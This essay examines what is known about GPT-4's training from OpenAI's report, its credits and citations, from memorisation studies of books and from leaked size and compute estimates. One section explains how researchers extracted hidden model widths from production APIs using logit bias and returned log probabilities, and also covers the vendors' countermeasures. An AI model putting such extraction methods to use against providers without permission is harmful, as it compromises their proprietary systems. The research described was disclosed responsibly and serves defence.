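OpenAI declined to describe how it built GPT-4, but some facts about the training appear in the report's footnotes, a chart label, the credits and the references. OpenAI states some of them outright, usually while discussing something else. Others can be inferred with near certainty from a label or a job title, and a few are only hinted at.

OpenAI acknowledges that it used GPT-4 for help with wording throughout the report, so an unusual word may not have been anyone's deliberate choice. The editing was also hurried in places. A caption in the system card ends with the words "fixes to plot legend and title", evidently a note that somebody forgot to delete. Hurried editing makes unplanned disclosures more likely, but it also makes any single word less reliable as evidence.

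### What the dates rule out

OpenAI says in the system card that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. This must mean pre-training, because OpenAI was still working on "non-final" versions in February 2023. OpenAI also mentions working on the model and its release plan since early August, so pre-training probably ended around the start of that month.

Most of GPT-4's pre-training data stops in September 2021. The GPT-4 Technical Report says in a footnote that the pre-training and post-training data both include a small amount of more recent material, so a correct answer from GPT-4 about an event in 2022 doesn't contradict the report.

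The two dates give a rough limit on how long the training run lasted. Developers normally collect and clean most of their text before a run begins, so GPT-4's run probably started after September 2021 and took less than eleven months. OpenAI's launch post said the GPT-3.5 test run took place "a year ago", in about March 2022, which leaves around five months for GPT-4. "A year ago" may be a round figure, though, so the limit could be a couple of months longer.

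ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, three months after GPT-4's pre-training ended, so its users' conversations must have entered GPT-4's training during post-training. This fits OpenAI's use of flagged ChatGPT answers to train the reward models against hallucination.

### What OpenAI let slip about the data

Near the start of the report, OpenAI mentions two kinds of pre-training data, public and licensed. The system card's section on privacy lists three kinds of data that GPT-4 learned from: "licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". OpenAI doesn't explain "created". Because the list covers all of GPT-4's training, the word could refer to the answers that contractors wrote for the imitation stage and the examples that GPT-4 generated for its own safety training. The list is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI also wrote or generated text for pre-training.

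OpenAI is more specific about sexual content. Before pre-training, it used classifiers and a list of words to find and remove documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic text content". It doesn't say how many documents it removed. Elsewhere it gives erotic content as one example of the material it reduced for breaking its usage policies, but it describes no filter for any other kind, such as instructions for making weapons. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI had one.

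OpenAI also disclosed that it removed personal information from the training data "where feasible" and, in a footnote, that the "majority" of the pre-training data is in English. That could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

### A label on a chart

The report's main text describes the second of its two calibration charts only as showing the post-trained model, but the chart is labelled "ppo". This stands for proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. A reader could infer from the label with some confidence that OpenAI had used PPO on GPT-4, and the system card confirms this by naming the algorithm.

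The label doesn't show whether PPO or the earlier imitation stage damaged the calibration, because OpenAI published no chart for the model between the two stages.

### What the credits show

The credits group OpenAI's staff by task and list a leader for many of the tasks. Some of the titles show how OpenAI organised the work.

| Credit | What the work involves | What its existence shows |
|---|---|---|
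| Hardware correctness | Finding chips that give wrong results without crashing | The run was big enough for such faults to matter |
| Triton lead | Triton is a language for writing kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips | OpenAI wrote some of its own low-level chip code |
| Long context | Making the model handle longer texts | OpenAI treated this as a project separate from the main pre-training |
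| Synthetic data | Producing training examples with a model | OpenAI used such examples in post-training |
| Data flywheel lead | Turning use of a product into training data, which improves the product and attracts more use | OpenAI had an organised way of learning from its users |
| Vision | Adding image input | Image input needed its own research and training |

None of these titles includes a quantity, such as the number of chips used. Eight people worked on hardware correctness for pre-training, for instance, but a run would need such a team whether it used five thousand chips or fifty thousand.

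OpenAI said the final model could handle longer texts than the versions the Alignment Research Center had tested. Together with the credits for long context, this strongly implies that OpenAI extended GPT-4's context length after it had a working model. Ordinary attention, the part of a Transformer that mixes information between positions, compares each token with every earlier one, so a text four times as long needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. That explains why Phil Tillet, the Triton lead, has a separate credit for long-context kernels. The credit doesn't show whether he made ordinary attention faster or helped replace it with something that needs less computation.

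Similarly, the most likely explanation for the vision credits is that OpenAI trained the model on images in a separate run. Under "training run babysitting", which means watching a run and dealing with crashes and other problems, OpenAI lists 24 people for pre-training and nine for vision. The vision team also had its own credits for architecture research and scaling up the computer cluster.

The exam results slightly support this. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored a 5 on AP World History without vision and a 4 with it. That would be a little odd if the only difference were whether the model could see the pictures. But GPT-4's answers involved some randomness, which could easily account for a one-point difference.

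Kahn's article from the day after the launch mentioned both GPT-4's simulated conversations and feedback from ChatGPT users, which confirmed the clues in the credits for synthetic data and the flywheel. Both credits appear under reinforcement learning and alignment, so they are not evidence that pre-training used synthetic text.

OpenAI credits four people with legal work, and two of them, Che Chang and Sheila Dunning, are also credited with work on the pre-training data. Lawyers might have negotiated the licences or reviewed copyright and privacy risks. The overlap suggests that OpenAI took legal advice on the data while preparing it, but not what the advice was.

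### Tensor Programs V

The most informative citation is to *Tensor Programs V*, which bears on OpenAI's need for training methods that behave predictably at every size. In that paper, Yang, Hu and colleagues from Microsoft and OpenAI tuned the settings on a small model and then used them on a large one without further tuning. They published it in 2021, and OpenAI cites the 2022 version.

Copying settings from a small model doesn't normally work, because the best learning rate changes with the model's width, the number of values that each layer passes on for every token. A simplified calculation shows why. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and many of those changes push the sum in the same direction. The output therefore moves by about

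learning rate × width.

With a hypothetical learning rate of 0.001, the outputs of a layer 256 values wide change by about 0.26 per step, and those of a layer 8,192 values wide change by about 8.2. A rate that suits the small model could therefore make the large one unstable. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, addresses this by dividing the rate for such layers by the growth in width. The larger layer is 32 times as wide, so its rate becomes 0.001 / 32, or about 0.00003, and its outputs again change by about 0.26. µP has separate rules for the input and output layers and for the weights' starting values. An engineer can then search for a good base rate on the small model and use the rules to adjust it for the large one.

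EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that developers of models such as GPT-3 had found learning rates by expensive manual tuning. In one test of µP, the team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The larger model was about a twenty-sixth the size of the full GPT-3, so the test did not show how well the method works on the biggest models.

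The main evidence that OpenAI used µP for GPT-4 is who wrote the µP paper. Five of its authors worked at OpenAI and appear in GPT-4's pre-training credits. Jakub Pachocki was the overall lead and the optimisation lead, Szymon Sidor was his deputy for optimisation, David Farhi managed the optimisation team, and Nick Ryder led architecture and data. Igor Babuschkin belonged to the optimisation and architecture group. The people in charge of choosing GPT-4's settings had therefore helped to develop µP as a method for doing so. In *µTransfer*, a blog post about the paper, Microsoft recommended the method for GPT-3 and "potentially larger successors".

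OpenAI's forecasts are also consistent with the use of µP. If µP had worked, the small runs would have been well tuned and GPT-4's loss would have landed near the predicted line, as it did. But a developer could produce the same chart by finding the best settings for several small models, plotting how those settings change with size, and extrapolating to the large model. OpenAI's staff could have known µP thoroughly and still preferred this method, or used a modified version of µP that they never published.

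The claim that OpenAI used µP for GPT-4 was still hearsay three years after the launch. *revisiting neural network parameterizations for optimal performance* (2026), a blog post about choosing settings for large models, attributes it to "the word on the street". OpenAI probably did use µP or something close to it, but the citation alone doesn't establish that.

### The citations of mixture-of-experts papers

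The references also include two papers on mixture-of-experts models, which some readers took as a sign that GPT-4 was one. The final version of the report cites both in a group of 34 works, to support a general remark about recent interest and progress in language models. The group covers many rival models, including Meta's LLaMA, which came out in February 2023, six months after GPT-4 finished pre-training. OpenAI can't have based the pre-training on that paper, so a paper's inclusion in the group is very weak evidence that GPT-4 used its methods.

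OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to cite one of the two mixture-of-experts papers. The paper introduced ST-MoE, the model with the best earlier score on the ARC Challenge science questions, and OpenAI cites it for that score in its benchmark table.

*Tensor Programs V* appears in the same citation of 34 works, so its place in the text doesn't make it a better clue. It also isn't the only cited paper with authors who worked on GPT-4.

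| Technique in the cited paper | Authors who worked on GPT-4 | Their work on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| µP | Pachocki, Sidor, Farhi, Ryder, Babuschkin | Optimisation, architecture and data in pre-training |
| Balancing model size against the amount of data | Trevor Cai | Throughput lead in pre-training |
| Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly | Łukasz Kaiser | Long-context lead |
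| Mixture of experts (ST-MoE) | Barret Zoph, Liam Fedus, Irwan Bello | Mostly post-training, none in pre-training |

A citation and a shared author are not enough to show that GPT-4 used a paper's method. They link GPT-4 to the Universal Transformer as well as to mixture of experts, and OpenAI gives no other sign that GPT-4 was a Universal Transformer. The evidence for µP is stronger, because µP's authors ran the relevant part of the project and the method solves a problem that OpenAI describes. None of the three ST-MoE authors in the table appears in the pre-training credits, although OpenAI had to choose the architecture before pre-training began.

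The credits don't mention a mixture of experts or routing. That is weak evidence against GPT-4 being one, because OpenAI was keeping the architecture secret and was unlikely to print a job title that revealed it. The case that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts depends on later leaks, and the references add almost nothing to it.

OpenAI credits dozens of people with work on vision and prints examples of GPT-4 explaining pictures, but customers could use only text at launch, so even solid evidence that a team built something doesn't show that customers received it. A job title or a citation shows that people at OpenAI knew about a technique or worked on it. Concluding that the released model used it requires separate evidence, such as OpenAI's statement about PPO.

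## What outsiders measured by querying the model

OpenAI's customers could send GPT-4 any text and study its responses, so researchers didn't have to rely on clues in the report. Some looked for books in GPT-4's training data. Others found a way to measure the internal width of OpenAI's models from the probabilities that the API returned. OpenAI also published GPT-4's price, context lengths and tokeniser, which readers can use to try to estimate the model's size.

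### Guessing the missing name

In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Soni and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 knew particular novels. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained a person's name and no other names, hid the name, and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator silently curses someone for not giving her a short biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate". Nothing in the passage points to that name, so the model must have been lucky or known something about the book.

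The team used 100 random passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction dating from 1749 to 2020. One of the researchers took the same test without looking anything up and got every name wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have scored 0.6 per cent.

| Type of book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
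| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-4 scored far above these averages on a few famous books. It supplied the right name in 98 per cent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 per cent of those from the first Harry Potter novel and 57 per cent of those from *1984*. The last two are still in copyright in the United States.

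Chang and colleagues also searched the web for short strings of words from each book. GPT-4 tended to do better on books whose text turned up more often. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between its score and the number of Google results was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. For later books it was 0.37.

One result suggests that the test can detect training data. The team gave the same passages to BERT, an older Google model whose training sources are public. BERT scored close to zero on nearly every book but got 13 per cent of the names right in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers later found the novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sources.

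### Why a memorised passage doesn't prove that GPT-4 had the whole book

Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4's data in the same way to explain a correct name. The model may have been trained on the whole novel, or just on the passage as quoted on a fan's page. The sites where Chang and colleagues most often found text from copyrighted books included Goodreads, where readers post quotations, and the study sites Quizlet and LitCharts.

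GPT-4 could also get a name right without having memorised the passage. It might recognise the setting of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and name Alice, whom it could have learned about from any plot summary. This is less likely to explain correct answers for minor characters.

The Harry Potter score is much stronger evidence than any single passage because the team chose the passages at random, and readers' favourite quotations would be unlikely to include three-quarters of them. GPT-4 had probably seen most of the novel's text in some form, but the test can't show whether the text came from one complete copy or thousands of overlapping excerpts, or whether OpenAI found it on the open web or in a collection of pirated books. Similarly, when a developer hasn't disclosed its training data, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) claims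 only that the model trained on the sequences it reproduced, not that it trained on whole books.

A low score is even weaker evidence of what was in the training data, because models memorise text mainly when it appears there many times. GPT-4 could have trained once on a complete but obscure novel and still failed nearly every question about it. Its score of 1.7 per cent on novels by Black authors therefore doesn't show that OpenAI left those books out.

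### A later test with surprising words

Many texts contain no characters' names, so *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) hid other words that were hard to guess. It used BERT to find words with a high surprisal, meaning they were unlikely in their context. In one example, the narrator tells someone "you're basically a hexagon". A model that restores "hexagon" has probably seen the sentence before.

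The researchers tested gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on about 8,000 book excerpts. About half came from well-known books and the rest from books published in 2023, after the model's training data ended. The researchers counted an excerpt as memorised if GPT-4 restored at least two of the surprising words.

With the best method of choosing the words, the test flagged 63.9 per cent of the excerpts from well-known books, and 82.6 per cent of the excerpts it flagged came from those books. These figures imply that it also flagged about 13 per cent of the excerpts from the new books, which GPT-4 had almost certainly never seen. A flag on one excerpt is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4 had seen it, but well short of proof. A more common method, which gives the model the first 50 words and compares its continuation with the original, was only slightly more accurate than guessing.

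The study isn't fully independent of the earlier one, because it assumed, partly based on Chang and colleagues' results, that the well-known books were in the training data. It does confirm that GPT-4 memorised far more than GPT-3.5, for which the same test flagged only 10.5 per cent of the well-known excerpts. Larger models generally memorise more, so this fits Pachocki's remark that GPT-4 was the larger of the two, but it doesn't show how much larger.

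More recent studies have mostly tested GPT-4's successors. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) had models continue a text many times and measured how much the continuations overlapped with the original. They found that newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test this way than GPT-3.5.

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o recognised text from 34 technical books, including paywalled sections, which it was less likely to know from quotations on the open web. It scored 0.82 on the paywalled text, where 0.5 is chance, but the margin of error was wide because there were so few books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that the longest nearly word-for-word passage of Harry Potter extracted from GPT-4.1 was 821 words, compared with 9,070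 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results can't establish what was in the original GPT-4's training data, since OpenAI may have changed the data between models.

### Measuring a model's width from its outputs

In March 2024 two teams independently published a way to find a model's width, also called its hidden dimension. Both exploited how a model calculates its output. The model multiplies its final list of h numbers, where h is the width, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the width of such models is typically a few thousand, so the logits can't vary independently.

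For example, in a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, W might turn the two final numbers (a, b) into the logits a, b, a + b, 2a + b and a − b.

| Final numbers (hidden from the user) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | −1 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out that the third row is twice the first plus three times the second. The row from any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two, so the width is 2.

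With a real model, researchers collect more outputs than the likely width and count how many are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so they calculate singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. They then look for a sudden drop in those values. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on an open model with a width of 2,048 and found the drop at 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, they got 757 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

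OpenAI's API didn't return logits, but it did return the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose, usually to encourage or block a word. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias B to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that was already the likeliest. If y is a log probability that the API returned and z a logit, then for each of the four tokens

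z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

One query therefore gives four logits relative to R, and about 25,000 queries give all 100,000. To find just the width, researchers need logits for only slightly more tokens than the width.

### The models they measured

| Model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Measured but not published | $200 |
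| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Measured but not published | $800 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Between 4,600 and 4,650 as measured; 4,096 as guessed | Under $1,000 |

The table does not include GPT-4. Carlini and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's API was vulnerable to the attack, but they measured only the first five models in the table, for which OpenAI had given permission in advance. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

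The last row comes from Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They argued that the true width was probably 4,096, because faulty outputs could only make the width look too large and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, not a power of two. The measured range also includes 4,608, a multiple of 512 that a developer might well choose.

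Even an exact width for GPT-4 wouldn't have given its size. An ordinary Transformer has roughly

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

parameters, not counting the vocabulary. GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288 give 174 billion, close to the official 175 billion. If every layer kept that width but had eight experts in place of its single feed-forward block, which normally holds two-thirds of the layer's parameters, the total would be about 986 billion. The measured width would be the same in both cases. Finlayson and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-3.5. They guessed that it used about 7 billion parameters per token, like other models with a width of 4,096, but added that the total could be much higher in a mixture of experts.

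### How OpenAI and Google responded

According to their 2024 blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini's team thought of the attack in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

Both companies restricted queries that combine a bias with log probabilities. The attack is still possible, because an attacker can raise a token's bias little by little until the token becomes the most likely, and so calculate its logit without seeing any probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like GPT-3.5 this would take about 800,000 queries per output instead of 25,000, and raise the cost of mapping all its possible outputs from $512 to $16,384. Anthropic had never let customers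 add a bias, so this attack didn't work on its models.

A developer can also disguise the width by adding small random numbers to the last layer, which makes the model look wider than it is. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who is listed first on the GPT-4 report, helped Carlini and colleagues write code for this defence. A measured width is therefore trustworthy only if the developer hasn't tried to hide it or has confirmed it, as OpenAI did for the five models it checked.

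### What the tokeniser, context length, price and speed reveal

OpenAI released GPT-4's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, in a free software package, tiktoken. Its vocabulary is about twice the size of GPT-2's. Developers build a vocabulary from strings of characters that occur often in a sample of text, so the list is some evidence of what the sample contained, but the sample may have had a different mix of text from the training data. Outsiders can infer almost nothing about the model's size from the vocabulary. In a model as wide as GPT-3, the table of values for 100,000 tokens would hold 1.2 billion numbers, less than 1 per cent of GPT-3's parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

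GPT-4 came in versions with context lengths of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. When generating text, a Transformer normally stores two lists of numbers per layer for every earlier token. For a model of GPT-3's shape, with two bytes per number, this takes 4.7 megabytes per token, or 155 gigabytes for 32,768 tokens, nearly twice the memory of an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100. OpenAI must have spread this data over several chips, used a method that stores less, or built a model of a different shape, but which of these it did can't be determined from the context length alone.

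GPT-4's launch price gives an upper limit on how many parameters it used per token, but only under some generous assumptions. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens. A model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and an A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second. If OpenAI paid $2 an hour for each A100 and didn't sell at a loss, GPT-4 used at most about 8.4 trillion parameters per token.

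| Further assumptions | Most parameters GPT-4 could use per token |
|---|---|
| Chips reach 40% of top speed; no profit | 3.4 trillion |
| Chips reach 10% of top speed; no profit | 840 billion |
| Chips reach 10% of top speed; price is five times the cost | 170 billion |

The upper limit varies twentyfold depending on assumptions that outsiders can't check. If OpenAI was selling at a loss to attract customers, there is no upper limit. The price doesn't set a lower limit either, because a company can charge a high price for a small model if nobody else has one as good. Even a precise estimate wouldn't give the total size of a mixture-of-experts model.

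Prices don't give a reliable estimate of GPT-4's size. GPT-4's prompts cost 15 times as much as ChatGPT's $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, and multiplying Finlayson and colleagues' figure of 7 billion for GPT-3.5 by 15 gives 105 billion parameters per token. But their figure is a guess about a model from 2024, the prices are from 2023, and the calculation assumes that OpenAI made the same profit on both models and ran them equally efficiently.

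Speed is similarly weak evidence of GPT-4's size. To write each new token, the chips must read all the parameters the model uses for it from memory, and an A100 reads about 2 trillion bytes per second. If GPT-4 wrote 20 tokens a second and each parameter took up two bytes, eight chips could read at most 400 billion parameters per token, while 64 chips could read 3.2 trillion. A customer who times the answers can't tell which limit applies without knowing the number of chips. OpenAI could also have had a small model draft several tokens for GPT-4 to check at once, which would make GPT-4 seem faster than this calculation allows.

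### Whether anyone can repeat the tests

OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-4, called snapshots, and the plain name "gpt-4" pointed to different snapshots at different times. Chang and colleagues used the plain name in a paper from May 2023, when it meant the March snapshot, gpt-4-0314. Anyone who ran the same program a year later was testing the June 2023 snapshot, gpt-4-0613.

Answers could also change for other reasons. Ravichander and colleagues tried prompts that The New York Times had used in its lawsuit against OpenAI to show GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. By May 2024 the prompts no longer produced exact copies, which the team thought was probably due to further post-training or an output filter. A model may therefore have learned from a text even if it no longer reproduces it.

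Finlayson and colleagues proposed a way to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits change but are still mixtures of the same basic outputs, OpenAI has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the basic outputs change, it has probably retrained the whole model. Nobody appears to have published a record of these changes for GPT-4, and the March 2024 restrictions made it much more expensive to start one.

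By late 2026 it was too late. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models it is withdrawing, gives most of the dates below.

| Model | Who tested it | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| ada and babbage | Carlini and colleagues | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | Probably Chang and colleagues | 26 March 2026 |
| babbage-002, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Carlini and colleagues | 28 September 2026 |
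| gpt-4-0613 | Ravichander and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Finlayson and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |

By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had removed gpt-4-0613 from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which implies that the October shutdown went ahead. A model that has been shut down is no longer available through the standard API, so researchers can put new questions to the original GPT-4 only if OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it says some developers may be able to arrange. They can still reanalyse the answers that earlier teams saved. Chang and colleagues, for example, put their full results for all 571 books online.

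## Leaks, executives' remarks and estimates of size and compute

Nobody published a measurement of GPT-4's size while researchers could still query the model. The commonly quoted figures, 1.8 trillion parameters and about 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, come from leaks in the summer of 2023.

### Hotz and the eight-part model

Journalists first reported a lower figure. On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's launch, the news site Semafor wrote that the model had 1 trillion parameters. Alan D. Thompson, who writes the AI newsletter The Memo, quotes the passage on his website. Semafor had spoken to eight people for the article, which was about OpenAI's history, but the passage doesn't show whether any of them supplied the number.

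The engineer George Hotz, best known for unlocking the iPhone and founding the self-driving company Comma.ai, discussed GPT-4's size on 20 June 2023 in *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. When a host suggested a trillion parameters, Hotz replied that GPT-4 had "220 billion in each head" and was an "eight-way mixture model", which makes 1.76 trillion in total.

Hotz named no source. He had just told the hosts that he knew "some rough numbers on the weights" but less about the training, and in their notes they describe the discussion as mostly rumour. He also seemed unsure of the technique, because he said OpenAI had trained the same model eight times, whereas developers normally train the experts and the router together as one model. He was probably repeating numbers he had heard secondhand.

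Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the AI software project PyTorch at Meta, wrote on Twitter that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it aloud. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI at Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at a mixture the day before. Parakhin is the only one of the three with an obvious way of knowing, since Bing ran on GPT-4, but he didn't state it outright. Chintala's remark shows that the rumour was going round, though he and Hotz may have heard it from the same person. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) noted that OpenAI had made no statement.

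### SemiAnalysis and the leaked summary

Three weeks later SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, published a much more detailed account for paying subscribers. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", without describing any of them. The next day a Twitter user called Yampeleg posted a summary and later deleted it. Thompson's website has a copy, which contains these figures:

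- about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers
- 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token, plus about 55 billion shared parameters for attention
- about 280 billion parameters in use for each token
- about 13 trillion training tokens, counting two passes through the text and four through the code
- 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 per cent of the chips' top speed
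- a cost of about $63 million, at roughly $1 per chip per hour.

SemiAnalysis probably had information beyond Hotz's remark. In *The AI Brick Wall*, published in January, before the launch, Patel (2023) had promised to explain which techniques GPT-4 would use to get past the limits of ordinary models. A newsletter with contacts among chip suppliers could plausibly learn how many chips OpenAI used. But those contacts wouldn't normally know how many tokens GPT-4 was trained on, so that figure would have to come from a source much closer to the training team.

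Hotz's and SemiAnalysis's accounts look like versions of the same information. Two of SemiAnalysis's 111-billion-parameter experts add up to 222 billion, close to Hotz's 220 billion, and the two accounts' totals are almost equal. Hotz also said GPT-4 did "16 inferences", which could be a garbled version of 16 experts. If so, the accounts don't confirm each other, because both may come from the same few people.

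Patel and Wong also argued from GPT-4's speed that it must be a mixture of experts. By their calculation, even eight H100s, the successors to the A100, couldn't read a trillion parameters from memory fast enough for an ordinary model to generate 33 tokens a second. GPT-4 generated text at human reading speed on older chips. This is a good argument against a very large ordinary model on eight chips, but it assumes that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters. An ordinary model with 200 billion parameters could have been just as fast.

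### Errors and guesses in the summary

Some of the leaked numbers are consistent with one another. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each, plus 55 billion for attention, make 1.83 trillion, and two experts plus attention make 277 billion. A run of 90 to 100 days that ended around the start of August 2022 would have begun in late April or early May, which agrees with the dates OpenAI published.

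The summary also matches two clues in OpenAI's credits. It describes OpenAI pre-training the model on 8,000 tokens at a time and later extending it to make the 32,768-token version, and adding image input in a separate stage with about 2 trillion more tokens. But OpenAI's report had been public for four months by then, so a careful reader could have guessed both.

Other parts are wrong or speculative:

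- The summary gives about 560 teraFLOP, or trillion operations, for writing one token. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 0.56 trillion, so the figure is a thousand times too high.
- It lists RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, as a source of training data. Researchers in Abu Dhabi released RefinedWeb in June 2023, ten months after GPT-4's pre-training ended.
- It suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a hand-collected set of college textbooks, which the writer labels as personal opinion.
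- The $63 million doesn't quite follow from the other numbers. At $1 an hour, 25,000 chips cost $54 million to $60 million over 90 to 100 days.

A harder test is whether the architecture is possible. An ordinary Transformer layer's 12 × width² parameters divide into about 4 × width² for attention and 8 × width² for the feed-forward block, which the experts replace. Each expert should therefore be twice as large as the attention, and 111 billion is twice 55 billion. With 120 layers, a width of about 10,750 gives both numbers:

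4 × 120 × 10,750² ≈ 55 billion

8 × 120 × 10,750² ≈ 111 billion

However, according to the summary, OpenAI also used multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the attention's work. It needs only about 2 × width² parameters, which would bring the attention to about 28 billion parameters. Either OpenAI used an unusual layer shape or one of the details is wrong. The difference would lower the parameters per token only from 277 billion to about 250 billion, so it has little effect on the compute estimate. But the mismatch suggests that somebody may have calculated part of the description instead of copying it from an OpenAI document.

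The figures also changed as people repeated them. Thompson's own one-line summary gives 15 experts of 120 billion parameters each, perhaps because the leaked text also mentions spreading the model over 15 groups of chips. Fortune (2024) gave a range of 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters.

### Altman's remark about the cost

Only one of these figures came from an OpenAI executive. In April 2023, before the leaks, someone at an MIT event asked Sam Altman whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He said it had cost more than that and didn't elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

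Altman knew the cost, but he didn't say what his figure included. It could cover only the chips for the final run, or it could also cover failed runs, smaller experiments, staff and post-training. The leaked hardware figures come to about 57 million chip-hours if the run took 95 days, the middle of the leaked range. At $1 an hour that is $57 million, well below Altman's minimum, but at $2 it is $114 million. His remark therefore contradicts the leaked cost only if he meant the final run alone, and it is consistent with the leaked hardware figures either way.

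### Nvidia's keynote

In March 2024, Nvidia used a 1.8-trillion-parameter model called "GPT-MoE" (for "mixture of experts") as an example in its annual conference keynote. The name and size fit the leaked description of GPT-4, and many people took the example as confirmation of the leak.

Nvidia was in a good position to know, because it made the chips that OpenAI trained on and works closely with its largest customers. But the leaked number had been public for eight months, and Nvidia could have used it as a realistic example for its slides. The label also doesn't name GPT-4, and a supplier's slide isn't a disclosure by OpenAI.

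Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also gave a figure for compute. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports that he said a model with trillions of parameters and trillions of training tokens would need "30 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3 × 10²⁵. That is about 40 per cent more than the leaked total. An ordinary model with 1.8 trillion parameters would use that much compute on 2.8 trillion tokens, so Huang may have multiplied two round numbers to illustrate the scale, and his figure is weak evidence about GPT-4's training run.

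### Two calculations of the training compute

The leaked figures allow a reader to estimate GPT-4's training compute from the model and from the hardware. The calculation from the model uses the rule of six operations per token for each parameter in use:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The calculation from the hardware multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed they reached. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds:

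25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 million × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The results differ by about 2 per cent, but all the inputs come from one leaked summary, so the agreement is not strong confirmation. A writer who knew or guessed the model's size and token count could have worked out the total, then chosen a share of the hardware's top speed that gave a matching result.

The summary's figure for chip efficiency, 32 to 36 per cent, seems to have been calculated from its other figures rather than measured separately. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations by the most that 25,000 chips could perform gives 32 per cent for 100 days and 35 per cent for 90 days.

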